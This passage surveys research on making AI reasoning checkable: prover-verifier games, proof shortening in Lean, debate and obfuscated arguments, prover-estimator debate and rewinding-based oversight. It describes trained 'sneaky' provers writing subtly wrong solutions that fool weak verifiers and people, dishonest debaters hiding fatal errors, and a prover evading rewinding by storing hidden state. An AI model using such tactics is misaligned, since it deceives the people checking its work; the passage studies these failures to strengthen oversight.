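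That hasn't happened with the August result about the share of zeros on the critical line. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, gives a new proof based on older papers by Enrico Bombieri and by Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu. Ye asks whether someone could have combined their methods 26 years before Claude.

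## Experiments with weaker checkers: prover-verifier games and prover-estimator debate

The rewritten versions of the Riemann proof suggest that a machine's proof is readable largely to the extent that people ask for it to be. A controlled test requires training the same model in different ways and seeing how well people can check the results. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran such a test at OpenAI with school arithmetic, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. *Legibility* is how easily a reader can follow and check an argument.

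### Training for correct answers alone

Researchers took a model from the GPT-4 family that had learned from human-written solutions and trained it on word problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the text was largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

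Seventy-five people had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and never learned whether their judgments were correct. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. Checking matters most on problems that the model cannot reliably solve, and their accuracy fell most on those problems.

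In this experiment, selecting arguments for success made them harder for people to check. The time limit probably enlarged the effect, since a longer solution leaves less time for each step. The experiment doesn't show how people would have done with an hour.

Later work on language models finds that the effect depends on the training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) studies monitorability, meaning how faithfully and informatively a model's written reasoning reflects its internal computation. It finds that monitorability sometimes improves early in training that rewards only checkable answers, especially when the training data are varied and include instruction-following tasks. Getting better at the problems did not by itself make the reasoning more transparent. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether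 a second model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Also rewarding this during training improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy.

### Training against a smaller checker

Kirchner's group then trained the model in a *prover-verifier game*. The large model is the prover, and a much smaller one, with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute in the main experiment, is the verifier. Each round has two stages:

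1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that the verifier scores highly.

The prover's solutions, including the sneaky ones, then go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so an old trick stops working.

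In the theory behind the game, the verifier's score is the probability that a solution is correct, but in the experiment the verifier learned only by comparing pairs of solutions. Its score therefore ranks solutions and is not a calibrated probability. The prover's reward also depends on how a solution's score compares with the scores of other solutions. Suppose four helpful solutions to one problem score 3, 1, 0 and 0, for an average of 1. The first earns 2 if its answer is right and −2 if it is wrong, and the other three earn −1 either way. A correct solution with a low score can thus earn less than a wrong one that scores slightly above average.

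The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution calculates Shawna's age correctly but then gives 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and gets 75 for the father's age instead of 45, but its arithmetic is correct, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic would miss the mistake.

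By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as those from the starting model. But the prover gained only half as much accuracy as it did when trained for correctness alone, a loss researchers call the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60% for this prover and 80% for the one trained for correctness alone, which implies that the starting model solved about 40%.

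There is weaker evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people judged the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Training that rewarded only a high verifier score, with no helpful or sneaky role, produced no significant change in human accuracy, but that result comes from the same pilot.

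The size of the verifier also mattered. Training worked similarly when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's compute. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and the prover produced repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, but they did not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

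The method needs problems with known answers, so it doesn't apply directly to open conjectures. A prover trained on solved problems might still write clearly about unsolved ones, but the experiment used a single set of school problems and didn't test this.

### Solving first and explaining later

The legibility tax may arise because the model uses the same text to find the answer and to explain it. Kirchner's group suggested separating the two jobs, and Kim and Lee did so with much smaller models. They trained a solver for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a weak verifier without changing the final answer.

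| Model | Accuracy on school problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

If the solver's answer is wrong, the translator must still keep it, but it loses reward for making the solution convincing. An ideal translator would therefore write an unconvincing solution whenever the answer is wrong.

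The translator kept almost all of the solver's accuracy, and its text became shorter and more structured. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the new text easier to check. They note that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover had no space to reason before writing its solution.

### Shorter Lean proofs

A Lean proof can also be rewritten in a second stage, and the kernel can confirm that the new version is still valid. Provers trained only to get proofs accepted often write very long ones. One such system, Seed-Prover, used 4,357 lines for the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 16 times the length of an ordinary written proof. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten such proofs without human examples of how to do it.

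Training began with 145,000 machine-written proofs. The model proposed four shorter versions of each, Lean rejected the invalid ones, and the model trained on the shortest valid version if it cut the length by at least 20%. The process then repeated with the shortened proofs. Another version of the model was trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the proportion of the proof removed.

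To shorten a new proof, a simple program first deletes tactics that do nothing. The model then writes many candidates, keeps the shortest valid one and starts again from there. The table gives lengths in Lean tokens, which are roughly the separate words, numbers and symbols in the code.

| Source of proofs | Number of proofs | Average length before | Average length after | Average cut per proof |
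|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 194 | 334 | 75 | 88% |
| Putnam competition | 75 | 1,468 | 811 | 57% |
| 2025 Olympiad | 4 | 22,665 | 11,737 | 50% |

The average cut per proof gives short and long proofs equal weight. Long proofs shrank by a smaller percentage, so the total length of the Putnam proofs fell by only 45%.

Shortening a proof usually made it run faster. Of the 75 Putnam proofs, 50 sped up by more than 10%. Some became much slower, typically because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a brief command to check every case. Selecting for low running time instead of length removed these slow proofs from the miniF2F results and still shortened most proofs considerably.

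Gu and colleagues don't report testing whether people found the shorter proofs easier to read. One Putnam proof was cut from 1,097 tokens to 76, which must make it less work to read. But a command that checks every case can be short without explaining why the theorem is true. The length measure also ignores comments, so it doesn't encourage the model to write any.

Experiments with weaker models as readers also suggest that shorter isn't always clearer. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 samples of the reasoning that 12 open-weight models wrote before answering. They gave two small models increasingly long portions of each sample and measured how often the small models answered correctly. Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest reasoning, averaging 686 tokens compared with 5,716 for the model that wrote the longest,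 but ranked only seventh for helpfulness.

The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, ranked eleventh in helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking was third in accuracy and first in helpfulness, and the overall correlation between the two was only −0.39, so Roytburg and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the best-performing models help weaker ones least. The samples were also working notes, not finished proofs.

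### Obfuscated arguments

Even a clearly written argument can be too long for anyone to read in full. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way to check such arguments by reading only a small part of them. In one version, an AI system splits its claim into subclaims and an opponent picks one to challenge. The first system then splits that subclaim, and this continues until a person can judge the subclaim that remains.

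Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. In their 2020 post *Debate update*, they reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

For example, suppose a dishonest debater, Alice, claims that 8,051 is prime. Any composite number has a factor between 2 and its square root, which for 8,051 is about 89.7. Alice therefore makes three subclaims: 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60, and none from 61 to 89. Her opponent, Bob, can find the factor 83 and challenge the third subclaim.

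If 8,051 is replaced with a 600-digit product of two large primes, a fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but no published method can find its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. They know that one of the three subclaims is false, but neither knows which. If Bob guesses, he has a one in three chance of choosing correctly, and he has to keep guessing correctly through more than 600 further splits. He will almost certainly end up challenging a true claim, and Alice will win.

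### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

*Prover-estimator debate* no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, make Alice the prover, who splits up claims, and Bob the estimator, who gives probabilities. The debate works as follows:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. Alice gets a small bonus that is larger the more Bob's probability agrees with her.
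2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the claim that Alice split.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses. Bob's gains and losses are the reverse.
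5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. In the last round, a human verdict replaces the new probability.

The stakes rise in each round, so that a contradiction exposed late in the debate outweighs any earlier losses.

Suppose Alice claims that the 600-digit number is prime and makes three subclaims, each that a different range contains no factor. She has chosen the ranges so that the factor is equally likely to be in any of them. For simplicity, suppose a judge can check one range directly. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0. He says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 2/3 probability of being true.

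Alice picks a subclaim and says that 2/3 is too low. If the judge finds the subclaim true, which happens two times in three, she gains 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Otherwise she loses 2/3. Her average gain is

2/3 × 1/3 − 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.

Bob has avoided losing without knowing where the factor is.

If the number really is prime, every subclaim is true. If Bob still gives the same probabilities, Alice can pick any subclaim, say that 2/3 is too low, and gain 1/3 every time. Bob does better by admitting that the number is prime, which leaves Alice with only her opening bonus, 1/9 in this example. Alice therefore earns at least 1/9 by telling the truth and 0 on average by lying, and training can use that difference to reward honesty.

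The presumption of independence would hurt Bob here. If he gave each subclaim a 2/3 probability and treated them as independent, he would imply an 8/27 probability that all three are true, although he had said 0 for the main claim. Stakes in that round are a third of those in the last, so Alice could gain 8/81, or about 0.10, by predicting that his 0 was too low, almost as much as the 1/9 she would get for telling the truth.

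Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that keep Alice from gaining much, on average, by predicting their errors. This resembles the condition that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Bob needs more computing than Alice, and the paper's bound on how much more grows at least eightfold with each additional subclaim per split, so the method is practical only if each split produces only a few subclaims.

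### Sound arguments that the estimator can defeat

The guarantee for an honest prover requires that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and that her way of splitting the claim is *stable*. A split is stable with constant ρ if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρ × ε of being wrong. A small ρ means that slight doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

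A proof with many steps is usually unstable, because one false step is enough to ruin it. Suppose Alice presents a correct proof with 1,000 steps. Bob can claim that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives every step a 99.9% probability of being correct but gives the whole proof a probability of 0. If Alice objects that the probability of any one step is too low, she gains only 0.001. The protocol's main weakness is that Bob can defeat a sound argument with almost no penalty by spreading a little doubt over many subclaims.

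Splitting the proof into small groups of steps doesn't solve the problem. A proof with 729 steps takes six levels of three-way splits, and the reward that the theorem guarantees Alice for honesty falls to 1/2,187. Training would need thousands of debates to detect such a small advantage reliably.

Arguments from many separate pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug works, and 400 out of 600 do. Bob has to cast doubt on 100 of the 400 to overturn the majority. If he spreads that doubt evenly, he gives each supporting study a 1/4 chance of being flawed, and Alice gains 1/4 by pointing to any sound one. The constant ρ is 4, and it would stay 4 with 6,000 studies in the same proportions.

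A lying prover can't exploit instability, because the limit on dishonest gains holds whether or not the argument is stable. Instability instead disadvantages honest provers who have only unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol provides no way to distinguish a sound unstable argument from an obfuscated one. They suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for less exact ones. In mathematics, Bob's probabilities would therefore mostly help with what Lean's kernel can't check, such as whether a formal statement has the intended meaning.

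The first version of the work, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities, which depend on the other subclaims. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error, and the July 2026 version uses the separate probability of each subclaim. The theorem assumes that both players have found nearly the best strategies available to them, which ordinary training of language models may not achieve.

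### Rewinding the prover

Debate also needs an opponent that will argue for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement when the prover is an AI system whose state the checker can save and restore. The checker asks the prover a question, restores its earlier state and asks another. The prover has no memory of the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit the first. This protection fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the checker doesn't restore.

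The protocol is for long calculations that rely on many outside judgments, such as a person's answers to simple questions. The prover works out a complete record of the calculation, including every judgment, but doesn't send it. The checker uses rewinding to read a few parts of the record and confirm that the result follows from the listed judgments and that a random sample of those judgments is correct.

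A sample is enough only if the result is *robust*, meaning that changing a small share of the judgments would not change it. Suppose the result would survive changes to any 1% of the listed judgments. If the result is false, more than 1% of them must be wrong, so a sample of 110 has about a two in three chance of including a wrong one, and a sample of 460 has a 99% chance.

Guan and colleagues tried the protocol on calculations that used a small image classifier as the source of judgments. The largest calculation needed 67 million judgments. The checker used about 76 and took an eighth as long as repeating the calculation would have, not counting a one-time preparation step. For calculations with fewer than about seven million judgments, repeating the work was faster.

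Robustness and stability both exclude arguments in which one mistaken judgment could change the conclusion. The rewinding protocol applies this restriction only to the outside judgments, because it checks the exact steps separately. A calculation with millions of exact steps can pass, even though an error in any one of them would make the result wrong. In prover-estimator debate, Bob could spread his doubt over those steps.
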